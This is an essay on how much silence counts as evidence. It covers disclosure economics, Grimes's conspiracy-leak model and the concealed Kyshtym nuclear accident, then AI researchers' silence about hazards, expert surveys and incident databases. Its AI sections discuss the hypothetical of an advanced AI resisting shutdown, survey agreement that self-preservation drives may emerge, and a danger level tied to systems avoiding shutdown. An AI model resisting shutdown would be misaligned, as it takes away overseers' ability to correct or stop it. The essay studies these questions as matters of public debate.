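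This only works if the colleagues are independent of one another, as newspapers also have to be. A person who believed every rumour repeated often enough would believe many false ones. How much weight a report deserves also depends on the access of the person who brings it. Victoria's co-worker has no better access to the Canadian government than the *Times* does, so the paper's silence counts heavily against his report. Jim's colleague may have been in the car when the police pulled it over, and no reporter was, so silence in the news counts less against his.

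Victoria can also check in ten seconds by opening the *Times* website. Reading the *Free Press* more carefully wouldn't help Jim, because its coverage is in doubt. He would have to ask his colleague which streets the stops happened on, talk to Black neighbours, or read the *Michigan Chronicle*, the city's Black weekly.

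## What does silence show when those who know may want to keep quiet?

The Detroit police knew better than any reporter which drivers they were stopping, and they hadn't announced it. Jim would have been foolish to count their silence as further evidence that the stops weren't happening, because a police department that discloses such stops can expect complaints and lawsuits. A newspaper, by contrast, usually gains by printing the story. We can call it *independent silence* when a source would gain by speaking, and *interested silence* when the source would lose by speaking.

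Suppose *h* would embarrass the silent party. The reporting probability is then high for a good newspaper but low for the embarrassed party, whose silence is hardly evidence against *h*. His silence may even be evidence for *h*, because someone under suspicion has every reason to announce that *h* is false if he can prove it, so saying nothing may suggest that he can't. A newspaper's silence doesn't support *h* in this way, because newspapers don't usually report that something hasn't happened, such as that Canada is still at peace.

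For example, suppose a diner thinks there is a 20% chance that a restaurant failed its last hygiene inspection. Of the restaurants that passed, 70% put the certificate in the window, and those that failed have no certificate to show. If she sees no certificate, the odds that this one failed go up by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.3, and the probability rises from 20% to 45%.

### The unravelling argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a more general version of this reasoning in 1981. Suppose inspectors grade every restaurant in a town as good, fair or poor, with a third of the restaurants in each grade. Every owner gets a certificate showing the grade and can display it or hide it. A diner will pay £30 for a meal at a good restaurant, £20 at a fair one and £10 at a poor one. If she doesn't know a restaurant's grade, she will pay the average of the prices for the grades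 it might have.

If nobody displays a certificate, the diner pays £20 everywhere. A good restaurant can get £30 by putting its certificate in the window, so all the good restaurants do. An empty window now means that the restaurant is fair or poor, and the diner will pay only £15 there. The fair restaurants can get £20 by displaying their certificates, so they do too. Only the poor restaurants still have empty windows. The diner can work this out and pays them £10, so they no longer gain anything by hiding their certificates.

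Economists call this process *unravelling*. The diner ends up knowing every grade, even though nobody made the owners disclose anything. With more grades, the process would take more steps, but the last owners to keep quiet would still be those with the worst grade.

The argument assumes that certificates are hard to forge and that displaying one costs almost nothing. If displaying one costs the equivalent of £6 a meal, good restaurants still do it, but fair ones would be left with £14 and are better off taking the £15 without one. Unravelling then stops after one step, and an empty window means only that the restaurant isn't good.

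The diner must know that the owner has a certificate to show. Suppose inspectors have visited only half the restaurants in each grade. Owners with good and fair certificates still display them, but an empty window may mean only that nobody has inspected the kitchen. A meal at a restaurant with an empty window is worth £17.50 on average, so an owner with a poor certificate gains by hiding it.

For hazards, the assumption that fails most often is probably that those who know would speak up. A chemical company that says nothing about a valve may have found corrosion, or may never have looked. If outsiders can't tell which, the company may prefer not to look. It may also have a respectable reason for silence, since describing a weakness can help someone exploit it. The same difficulty arises when AI developers redact their safety reports.

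Finally, the diner has to notice the empty window and draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, had private information and could disclose or withhold it. The other, the receiver, then had to act on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. Both also stated their beliefs about the game.

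Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so silence was bad news, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Senders seem to have kept quiet because they foresaw that many receivers would not be sceptical enough.

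If diners overlook missing certificates and go on paying £20, the good restaurants still display theirs, but a fair restaurant gains nothing by joining them, so unravelling stops there. A poor restaurant then gets £20 for a £10 meal. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers to understand what silence means. A town council could also require every restaurant to display its certificate.

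People who are too trusting in a game about disclosure are unlikely to do better when reading a newspaper, where a company's omissions are much harder to notice. They also seldom get feedback they could learn from, because most never find out what the company knew.

### Would someone have talked?

Even if an organisation keeps quiet, someone who works there may talk. People often make this argument in reply to conspiracy theories. If thousands of people had known that the moon landings were faked, they say, surely one of them would have said so by now. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this argument into a formula.

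The model gives every insider the same small probability, *p*, of revealing the secret in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. It also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose the secret. If *N* people know it, the chance that at least one of them leaks it in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes uses this as the yearly rate of exposure. If the number of insiders stays the same, the probability that the secret has come out after *t* years is

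*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

where exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

Grimes estimated *p* from three American secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted as insiders | Years kept | Estimated leaks per million insiders per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
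| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He then used the lowest of the three figures. With 2,521 insiders, the yearly rate is about 0.01026. Multiplying by five years gives 0.0513, and 1 − exp(−0.0513) is 5%. So if that many people know a secret, there is a 5% chance that it will come out within five years. To keep the chance below 5% over ten years, no more than 1,257 people can know the secret.

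The original paper also considered secrets whose keepers gradually die. Its curves for this case showed the probability of exposure rising for some decades and then falling, which is impossible because a secret that came out in the twentieth year is still out in the fortieth. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula for this case with one that adds up the changing rate year by year. The results for groups of constant size did not change. For a single event whose witnesses were 40 years old on average, the corrected probability of exposure within ten years passes 5% at about 1,328 witnesses.

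Even after the correction, the yearly rate can't exceed 1, however many insiders there are, so a secret known to everyone on earth would still have a 37% chance of lasting a year. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counts in weeks instead of years, which gives a secret shared by the 886,640 employees of a group of drug and vaccine makers a 95% chance of coming out within 45 weeks. Counting in years raises that to just over three years. For groups of a few thousand, the choice of unit makes almost no difference.

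A more serious weakness is that *p* comes entirely from secrets that somebody exposed, so the sample leaves out the best-kept ones. Grimes concedes that this could make *p* too high, but thinks his figure is more likely too low, because he counted far too many people as insiders. For example, he included every employee of the National Security Agency, although most of them probably knew nothing about PRISM.

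The bias might be large. Suppose 100 organisations each have a secret, and each secret has a 2% chance of coming out in any year. After six years about 11 of them are out, having lasted about three years on average. Someone who studies only those 11 and reasons as Grimes did will estimate a yearly rate of about 23%, more than ten times the true rate. It is unclear whether Grimes's generous headcounts make up for an error of this size. In the discussion that followed nmrqip's comment, Martin Robbins objected that three cases, one of which gave a value some 60 times higher than the others, could not support a general value of *p*. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

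The dispute hardly matters for enormous conspiracies. NASA employed 411,000 people at its peak. Even if *p* were ten times lower than Grimes's figure, the chance of so many people keeping a faked moon landing secret since 1969 would be well below one in a thousand.

But people also say "someone would have talked" about small groups. Suppose 50 employees of a company know about a dangerous fault. By Grimes's figure, the chance that any of them reveals it within five years is about 0.1%. The much higher figure from the FBI case raises that chance to 6%, so five years of silence would lower a 20% suspicion that the fault exists to 19%.

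A single leak also doesn't always expose a secret. Frederic Whitehurst, who eventually exposed the FBI's forensic work, wrote hundreds of letters about it to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it didn't become a scandal until 1972. In both cases, an outsider who heard nothing would have been wrong to conclude that nobody had talked.

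### The explosion near Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plant that made plutonium for nuclear weapons near the town of Kyshtym in the southern Urals. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, describe how it happened. Staff had shut down the tank's faulty cooling system the year before, and its design made repair impossible. They had wrongly calculated that the waste would remain stable without cooling. The water in the waste slowly evaporated and left explosive salts, and a spark from a faulty instrument set them off.

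The blast released about 20 million curies of radioactive material. About 90% of it fell near the tank, and the rest drifted away in a cloud that contaminated at least 15,000 square kilometres to some degree. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people but did not publicly admit any of this until 16 June 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, the official news agency then explained that the accident had stayed secret because it happened at a military plant.

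By then the story had been public for more than twelve years. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, had told it in *Two decades of dissidence*, an article about dissident scientists in the *New Scientist* of 4 November 1976. He mentioned the explosion mainly to explain why Soviet nuclear physicists had turned against their government's policy on genetics. He wrote that the explosion had affected tens of thousands of people and killed hundreds. It did not occur to him that this would be news to Western experts.

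A few days later a reporter asked Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, to comment. Patterson (1979), reviewing Medvedev's later book, reports that Hill dismissed the story as science fiction and "a figment of the imagination", and that British and foreign media quoted him widely.

Medvedev had made mistakes. He put the explosion in 1958 and near the wrong town, and he thought that nuclear reactions had overheated buried waste. When the Soviet government announced the accident in 1989, it also claimed that there had been no casualties, though it had hidden the accident for three decades. But nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals and contaminated a large area, so Medvedev was right about the main point and Hill was wrong.

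The CIA had been receiving reports of an accident since May 1958. According to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a newspaper report from November 1977, the first came from Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels Fair. They independently said that people throughout the Soviet Union knew of an accidental atomic explosion.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* reproduces two later CIA reports. One, dated 4 March 1959, describes an accident in the winter of 1957, after which the food shops in one town closed and people queued at trucks for fresh supplies. The other, from February 1961, says a source had heard that land north of Chelyabinsk was contaminated and that the authorities had burned down villages there, letting the inhabitants keep only the clothes they were wearing.

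These reports were mostly hearsay, and they disagreed about the date and the cause. Kabakchi and colleagues write that Western intelligence services knew nothing about an accident of such a scale. The services may not have known the scale, but the CIA knew enough to doubt that Medvedev had imagined the accident. Hill may never have seen the CIA's reports.

In November 1977, after an American campaign group made a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency released 14 documents and withheld another 15. Three of the 14 were only a newspaper cutting and transcripts of foreign news. Two months later, the US Department of Energy told a congressman that it had known about the accident for some time.

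An intelligence agency keeps most of what it learns secret, whatever the subject, to protect its sources and methods. A newspaper reader in 1970 might therefore have put too much weight on American silence as independent evidence that there had been no nuclear disaster in the Urals. She could have reasoned that the United States would surely have publicized a disaster to embarrass the Soviet Union.

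A rival can also have an interest in keeping quiet. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an internal CIA memorandum, advised against publishing an account of the accident and warned that the agency could get caught up in the American debate about nuclear power. The memorandum came twenty years after the first reports, so it doesn't explain why the CIA kept quiet in 1958.

### What happened to the leaks

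If we count only the 10,000 evacuees as insiders, Grimes's formula gives a chance of about 53% that the secret would come out by the time Medvedev's article appeared. Reports of an accident began to appear almost at once. Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, mention a Copenhagen newspaper that reported a "catastrophic accident" in April 1958, though it connected this with weapons tests. An Austrian newspaper reported an accident at a Soviet atomic plant in 1959, and a review of nuclear incidents listed an unconfirmed report in 1962. None of these exposed the secret in Grimes's sense, because hardly anyone took them up.

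More evidence appeared after Hill's dismissal. In December 1976 Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, wrote to the *Jerusalem Post* about a drive through the region in 1960. He had passed a road sign with instructions not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres. He saw no villages or fields there, only the chimneys of destroyed houses.

Medvedev searched Soviet scientific journals. He knew the names of former associates who had gone to study the effects of the accident, and he noticed that those names had disappeared from the journals and did not return until the late 1960s. Their silence was evidence that something *had* happened, because he knew they were working and would normally have published. When censorship eased, papers appeared about "experimental" contamination of lakes, forests and animals at unnamed places. The contamination was far greater than any responsible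 scientist would have caused on purpose, and Medvedev used details in the papers to work out where it was.

Many American officials and scientists now accepted that there had been some accident, but still ruled out a waste explosion. The Department of Energy said it had been unable to conceive of a credible accident of that sort. The CIA memorandum called such an explosion "scientifically incredible". As late as 1982 Soran and Stillman, working at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, blamed the dead land on years of careless pollution, including acid rain. Scientists at Oak Ridge, another American nuclear laboratory, had meanwhile concluded that a waste explosion was the most likely cause.

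The doubters may have been sincere. But the Department of Energy also assumed that the Soviets had stored waste in the 1950s much as the Americans had, so an explosion in the Urals would have raised awkward questions about waste storage at home. When American nuclear regulators visited the Soviet Union and showed their hosts an article about the accident, the hosts said they knew nothing about it.

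### Which of Goldberg's conditions failed

For the reader in 1970, the condition that clearly failed was reliable coverage. She had the right kind of source, newspapers disposed to report nuclear disasters, and she had seen no report in them. But reporters couldn't travel freely around a secret weapons plant, Soviet censors kept the story out of print, and the foreign officials who had heard about it didn't publish what they knew.

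The problem was poor coverage rather than the sufficient-interval condition, even though the news did arrive after nineteen years. The story reached the British press because a biologist who happened to know it had gone into exile, and it might as easily have taken forty years. When coverage is this poor, no particular interval is long enough, so she could not have solved the problem by waiting a little longer.

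Hill's case is harder to judge, because he gives no reasons in his quoted remarks. He may have thought that he would have heard of such an accident, or, like the Americans, that waste could not explode. If he was relying on silence, he had less excuse than a newspaper reader, because he had encountered evidence of the accident, though he apparently did not recognise it. At a conference in Geneva in 1971, Soviet scientists presented research on radiation intense enough to kill whole stands of trees, which they described as an experiment. Patterson reports that nobody asked any questions about it, and that Hill was chairing the session.

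People in Sverdlovsk, who relied on rumour, were better informed than readers of the London newspapers. Several of them told Tumerman that there had been a great explosion at a military plant near Kyshtym, though they thought it was nuclear.

The papers that the NRC released include a memorandum that W. K. Benson, of the US Energy Research and Development Administration, wrote about Medvedev's claims in February 1977. Benson came close to drawing the right conclusion. He noted that there had been several reports of a nuclear accident in the Urals, all very vague. He added that, because the Soviet military programme was extremely secret, one would expect little more than rumours if an accident had occurred. By that reasoning, the vagueness of the reports was no evidence against them.

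## What does experts' silence about an AI hazard show?

Newspaper readers in 1976 could not work out for themselves whether nuclear waste can explode, so they had to rely on experts like Sir John Hill. Most people are in the same position when they hear a warning about AI. Suppose Anna watches a video in which the presenter argues that an advanced AI system would resist being switched off, whatever it was built to do, because it can't finish any task once it is off. Anna has no technical training and can't tell whether this is right. But she has never heard of AI researchers believing it, and she thinks they would have said so by now if it had any merit.

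### Must experts answer every objection?

Philosophers have recently disagreed about whether people like Anna may reason this way. The dispute goes back to John Stuart Mill, who held in *On Liberty* that we can be rationally assured of our opinions only if everyone is free to contradict them. As Levy explains, Ava Thomas Wright (2021) reads Mill as making an exception for scientists, who can establish a result from the evidence alone. Laypeople can't follow that evidence, so they can know the result only by trusting the scientists, and for that they need to be sure the scientists can answer any objection that might undermine it. Since laypeople can't tell which objections those are, Wright concludes that nobody should censor even bad objections.

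Hrishikesh Joshi (2025) goes further and argues that experts must actually answer objections in public, including poor ones, or laypeople lose their grounds for trusting them. Experts lose those grounds too, because each is an expert only in a "sub-sub-field" and has to trust others about the rest. On this view, if AI researchers never reply to the video, their silence takes away some of Anna's reason to trust them and gives her no reassurance.

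Levy replies that if this were right, no answer from the experts could help, because someone who can't tell a good objection from a bad one also can't tell a good answer from "smoke and mirrors". That seems a little too strong. A layperson can sometimes notice that an expert has dodged the question, and Levy mentions that philosophers have proposed judging experts partly by how they perform in argument. But it is hard to see how watching experts argue could support everything laypeople believe about science.

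He proposes that laypeople rely instead on a relative of Goldberg's conditional: "if that were a good objection, it would have been appropriately addressed by now". Anna may use it only if she is justified in believing three things:

1. If the objection were worth addressing, experts would have addressed it.
2. If it were good enough to change their minds, it would have changed them.
3. If they had changed their minds, she would have heard about it by now.

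Levy argues that anyone justified in trusting the experts is also justified in believing the first two, because experts who ignored good objections would not be reliable. The third also depends on the media. It fails for small corrections and obscure subjects, as in his climate-sensitivity and Santorini examples, but he thinks it holds for the broad outlines of the science that matters to public policy. Anna then doesn't need to see a reply. Even strong evidence that nobody has replied would not matter, provided she was justified in believing that somebody would have replied to a good objection. Like Ruth with her newspaper, she may be wrong about this without being able to tell.

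This account convincingly explains how people can dismiss a video that denies global warming, but it is less convincing for Anna's video. The denier is disputing a conclusion that climate scientists reached after decades of study, whereas AI researchers have established no comparable finding that advanced systems will let people switch them off. Anna has no expert finding to defend, so experts' silence is her only reason to dismiss the video.

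It is also unclear who the experts are. Someone may be very reliable about how to train an AI system without having studied what a much more capable one would do. Levy infers his first two conditions from the experts' reliability, which is sound only for the subjects on which they are reliable.

### Rejected, overlooked or withheld

A researcher who has said nothing about the presenter's argument may have considered and rejected it. She may also never have thought about it, in which case Levy's first condition fails. Or she may believe it and keep quiet, in which case the third condition fails because her opinion never reaches Anna.

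These silences differ greatly in their value as evidence. Suppose Anna gives the argument a 20% chance of being right. Suppose also that a researcher who examined it would reach the correct conclusion nine times out of ten, and would speak up if she thought the hazard was real. Her silence should then lower Anna's estimate to 2.7%. If the researcher has never considered the argument, or would keep quiet whatever she concluded, Anna should stay at 20%, because the researcher would be silent whether or not the argument was right. If Anna thinks these three cases are equally likely, silence should lower her estimate only to about 15%. The silence of more researchers adds no evidence if none of them has examined the argument.

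Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out how many AI experts know the basic ideas of AI safety. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. One of the terms he asked about was *instrumental convergence*, the idea in Anna's video that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation.

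The table shows how many respondents had never heard of a term or had only heard of it.

| Term | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably) | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% | 0% |
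| Markov random fields (a more specialised method) | 41% | 44% |

The abstract of Field's paper mistakenly states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The true figures are still low for an idea that safety researchers regard as basic, but the row for Markov random fields makes them less surprising. Many researchers don't know the terms of specialities other than their own, even within machine learning, which is Joshi's point about sub-sub-fields. The sample could also be unrepresentative in either direction. If people interested in safety were more likely to respond, the field as a whole knows even less about it than these figures suggest.

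A person can also accept an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems, and only 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". So when asked, about half of these experts accepted something close to the presenter's claim, though some may have formed the opinion on the spot. If Anna had taken their silence as rejection, she would have been wrong about half of them.

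Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the safety research rather than disagreeing with it. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought that people could always turn the systems off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry are more likely to read safety research, so this doesn't show that learning about it makes people worry. The sample also included up to about ten safety researchers, who knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

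One part of the survey counts against Field's suggestion. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. Reading a short passage is not the same as knowing the literature, but if many experts were sceptical only because they had never encountered the arguments, we would expect some of them to have changed their minds.

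Some respondents had clearly thought about the hazard and rejected it. One wrote that today's language models have no motivations or objectives of their own, and another complained that the passage contained no evidence. Opinions like these are evidence against a hazard, but a researcher who holds one may never publish it, since few people write papers about dangers they don't believe in. Anna can't tell that researcher's silence from the silence of one who has never considered the hazard.

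If a warning exists in many versions, an expert can also refute one and reasonably think she has dealt with the warning, while the version in Anna's video goes unanswered. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that critics tell them their work at the AI company Mechanize will destroy the world. They say they want to engage with these critics, but that there is no standard argument to respond to. Because they have a commercial interest in rejecting the warning, Anna should give more weight to their arguments than to the fact that they disagree.

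To find out whether experts have rejected a hazard or overlooked it, Anna can look for someone who says which step in the argument fails or describes a test. A researcher who has examined a hazard can usually do one or the other. She would expect to hear "Nobody serious worries about that" whether experts had rejected the hazard or overlooked it.

### Experts who play down what they believe

Researchers may also believe a warning but understate it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists have tended to do this, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

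Their evidence comes mostly from comparing the forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with what happened. In 2001 the panel predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Before the panel's 2007 report, observers found that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models predicted. The panel's scientists didn't know how to forecast this, so their projection of a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100 left out any acceleration in the flow of the ice. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

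Brysse and colleagues also describe what can happen to scientists who raise an alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases on the subject until it had a complete story. An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did form in 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic hole, suggested in an interview that climate scientists' own best guesses were often more alarming than those the IPCC published.

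The comparisons cover only a few quantities, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge, and not all the errors are underestimates. The panel's first report, for instance, predicted more warming than occurred. Brysse and colleagues consider their explanation in terms of scientists' values a plausible hypothesis. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg rejects the stronger claim that scientists completely underestimated the pace of climate change, saying that they have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. The two positions are compatible, because forecasts can be broadly right and still lean towards caution. The IPCC was also never silent about sea-level rise, but its readers would have been wrong to assume that it would have mentioned a rise of two metres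 if one were possible.

Nobody can yet check warnings about advanced AI against outcomes in this way, and the bias could instead be towards exaggeration. Sceptics have long accused climate scientists of exaggerating to get attention and funding, and AI researchers could have the same motives. Whether silence is informative depends on which pressure is stronger among the people concerned. Joshi argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* that if people have social incentives not to share evidence against a claim, the evidence one has is probably lopsided, and one should hold the claim less firmly. So if young researchers expect senior colleagues to laugh at anyone who worries about AI systems resisting shutdown, Anna should treat the young researchers' silence as very weak evidence. Levy thinks coverage may survive some censorship of public debate, as long as the experts have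 considered the objections and found them weak. But coverage would fail if pressure stopped the experts from saying what they had found.

Even when an expert is under no pressure to stay quiet, her silence shows only that she isn't sure enough to speak. Suppose she would warn the public only if she were at least 80% sure that a hazard was real. If she says nothing, she may still think it 40% likely. For many purposes that possibility wouldn't matter, but even a small chance of serious harm can justify action. An engineer would close a bridge if she thought it had even a 10% chance of collapsing.

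Surveys partly solve this problem because they reach people who would not have volunteered an opinion. The largest survey of AI researchers, by the research group AI Impacts, went to thousands of people who had published at NeurIPS. Field reports that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from progress in AI above 10%. Most of them had presumably never issued a public warning.

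### When experts are not silent

Anna might draw a broader conclusion, that if AI could cause a catastrophe, experts would have told everyone by now. The conditional is probably true, but experts have told everyone, so if Anna hasn't heard them, the fault lies in her own coverage. In May 2023 many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The International AI Safety Report 2026 sets out risks from general-purpose AI at length, including the possibility that people could lose control of it. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

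Once experts have spoken, Anna can no longer argue from their silence and has to weigh what they say. They disagree a great deal. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two statements are consistent, because people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves attention.

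*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects well-known people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The estimates range from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for making these estimates, and people differ over whether "doom" means extinction, a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation. An average of the estimates would therefore mean very little.

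Laypeople are badly placed to settle disagreements between experts, as the subtitle of *Expert Authority and Objectivity* says, and this dispute is no exception. Anna can still ask who has studied the particular hazard, whose earlier predictions came true, and who stands to gain. But she should not count every silent expert as a vote against the warning. Most AI researchers did not sign the 2023 statement, for example. Some disagreed with it, but others never saw it, or agreed and preferred not to sign.

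### Waiting for experts to agree

Many people who have heard these warnings are waiting for the experts to agree. They assume that if the danger were serious and close, the experts would agree about it by now. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argued that anyone who waits for that agreement will wait too long. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person can.

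Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone tries to appear calm and sees the others looking calm. He thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but people leave when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it too and nobody will think them foolish.

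Yudkowsky expects no such moment for AGI, partly because experts have often failed to see a technology coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. If the inventors were this wrong, their colleagues were even less likely to be right. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. They judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels with today's tools, and it feels hard however close the breakthrough is.

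He also doubts that experts have good grounds for their reassuring forecasts. In a 2017 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years when the question was about automating every occupation, but within 44 years when it was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. A reader of the essay pointed out that respondents who got the first version had already answered questions about particular occupations, which may have led them to give a later date for full automation. The gap is still too large for anyone to put much trust in either figure.

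Finally, any sign that AGI is close will be open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for a computer than they had thought. Yudkowsky expected people to respond to each new achievement the same way until AGI existed.

In Goldberg's terms, Yudkowsky denies that experts would have agreed by now if AGI were near. If he is right, their disagreement is hardly evidence that it is far away. Another reader, who thought AGI was further off than Yudkowsky did, objected that this reasoning was not probabilistic enough, since absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. She is right by Bayes' rule, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the evidence be weak.

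Grace (2021) accepts that embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger, but she doubts that fire alarms fix this. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people in groups stayed in their seats even though a real alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms mostly work by waking people up, or because someone in authority insists that everyone go outside. The world has usually acted on other dangers without an alarm. Concern about the ozone layer, genetic engineering and the climate began with a few people who were willing to look foolish, and it grew as evidence accumulated and others joined them. She expects the same with AI, though she admits that this process is not obviously enough.

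Experts' statements since then support parts of both arguments. Concern has grown much as Grace described, with no single event that convinced everybody. Grace also suggested that a warning from a famous scientist would be more like a fire alarm than any technical advance would be, because it lets other people worry without embarrassment. The 2023 statement was such a warning, from many scientists at once. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, says that many scientists are raising the alarm and that their number is growing quickly. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI could reach a danger level called ASL-4 between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic associates that level with, among other things, systems that can avoid shutdown indefinitely, which is close to the claim in Anna's video.

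Yudkowsky's prediction that experts would go on disagreeing has also held up. He imagined that, shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be saying that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and experts disagree about other things instead. In late 2025 Barnett and colleagues still dismissed the case for doom as unfalsifiable. But Yudkowsky's claim that people would probably remain in roughly the same state of uncertainty until very near the end now looks too strong. Field writes that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how experts saw progress towards human-level AI, and warns that survey results only a few years old may no longer hold.

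Grace's examples do not refute Yudkowsky's main point. Governments acted to protect the ozone layer while some people still doubted the danger, so action didn't require agreement. But someone determined to wait for agreement might still have waited too long. Anna could reasonably expect at least one expert to have warned the public about a serious danger from AI, and many have. She has much less reason to expect them all to agree before the danger arrives.

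## What does a lack of AI incident reports show?

Someone who can't tell what experts think of a warning can look for cases instead. Suppose Ben's daughter attends a school where software marks the essays, and a teacher tells him that it gives lower marks to children who speak another language at home. Ben searches a public database of AI incidents, finds nothing about essay marking, and decides that the teacher is mistaken. He thinks that if such software treated children unfairly, somebody would have reported it by now.

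Unlike Anna, who just assumed that AI researchers would have spoken up, Ben has looked. The database has well over a thousand entries, but how much we can conclude from finding nothing still depends on how entries get into it.

### How the databases collect entries

Researchers mostly use three collections of AI incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) describes starting the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes, whereas airlines had learned from a shared record of accidents. Anyone can submit an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by the middle of 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors happen to read a news article about an incident and send it in,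 rather than searching for incidents. Editors then decide whether to admit it. Under the database's guide for editors, a later article about the same event usually joins the existing entry. The database contained 1,460 incidents.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also relies on people to select entries from public sources. It covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and controversies as well as incidents (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*).

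The third collection is largely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Of about 1,000 such events a day, the monitor keeps between 10 and 30. It adds new articles to an event for only four days, so a later article can start a second entry for the same incident. By mid-2026 it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but many entries were duplicates or general stories about a trend.

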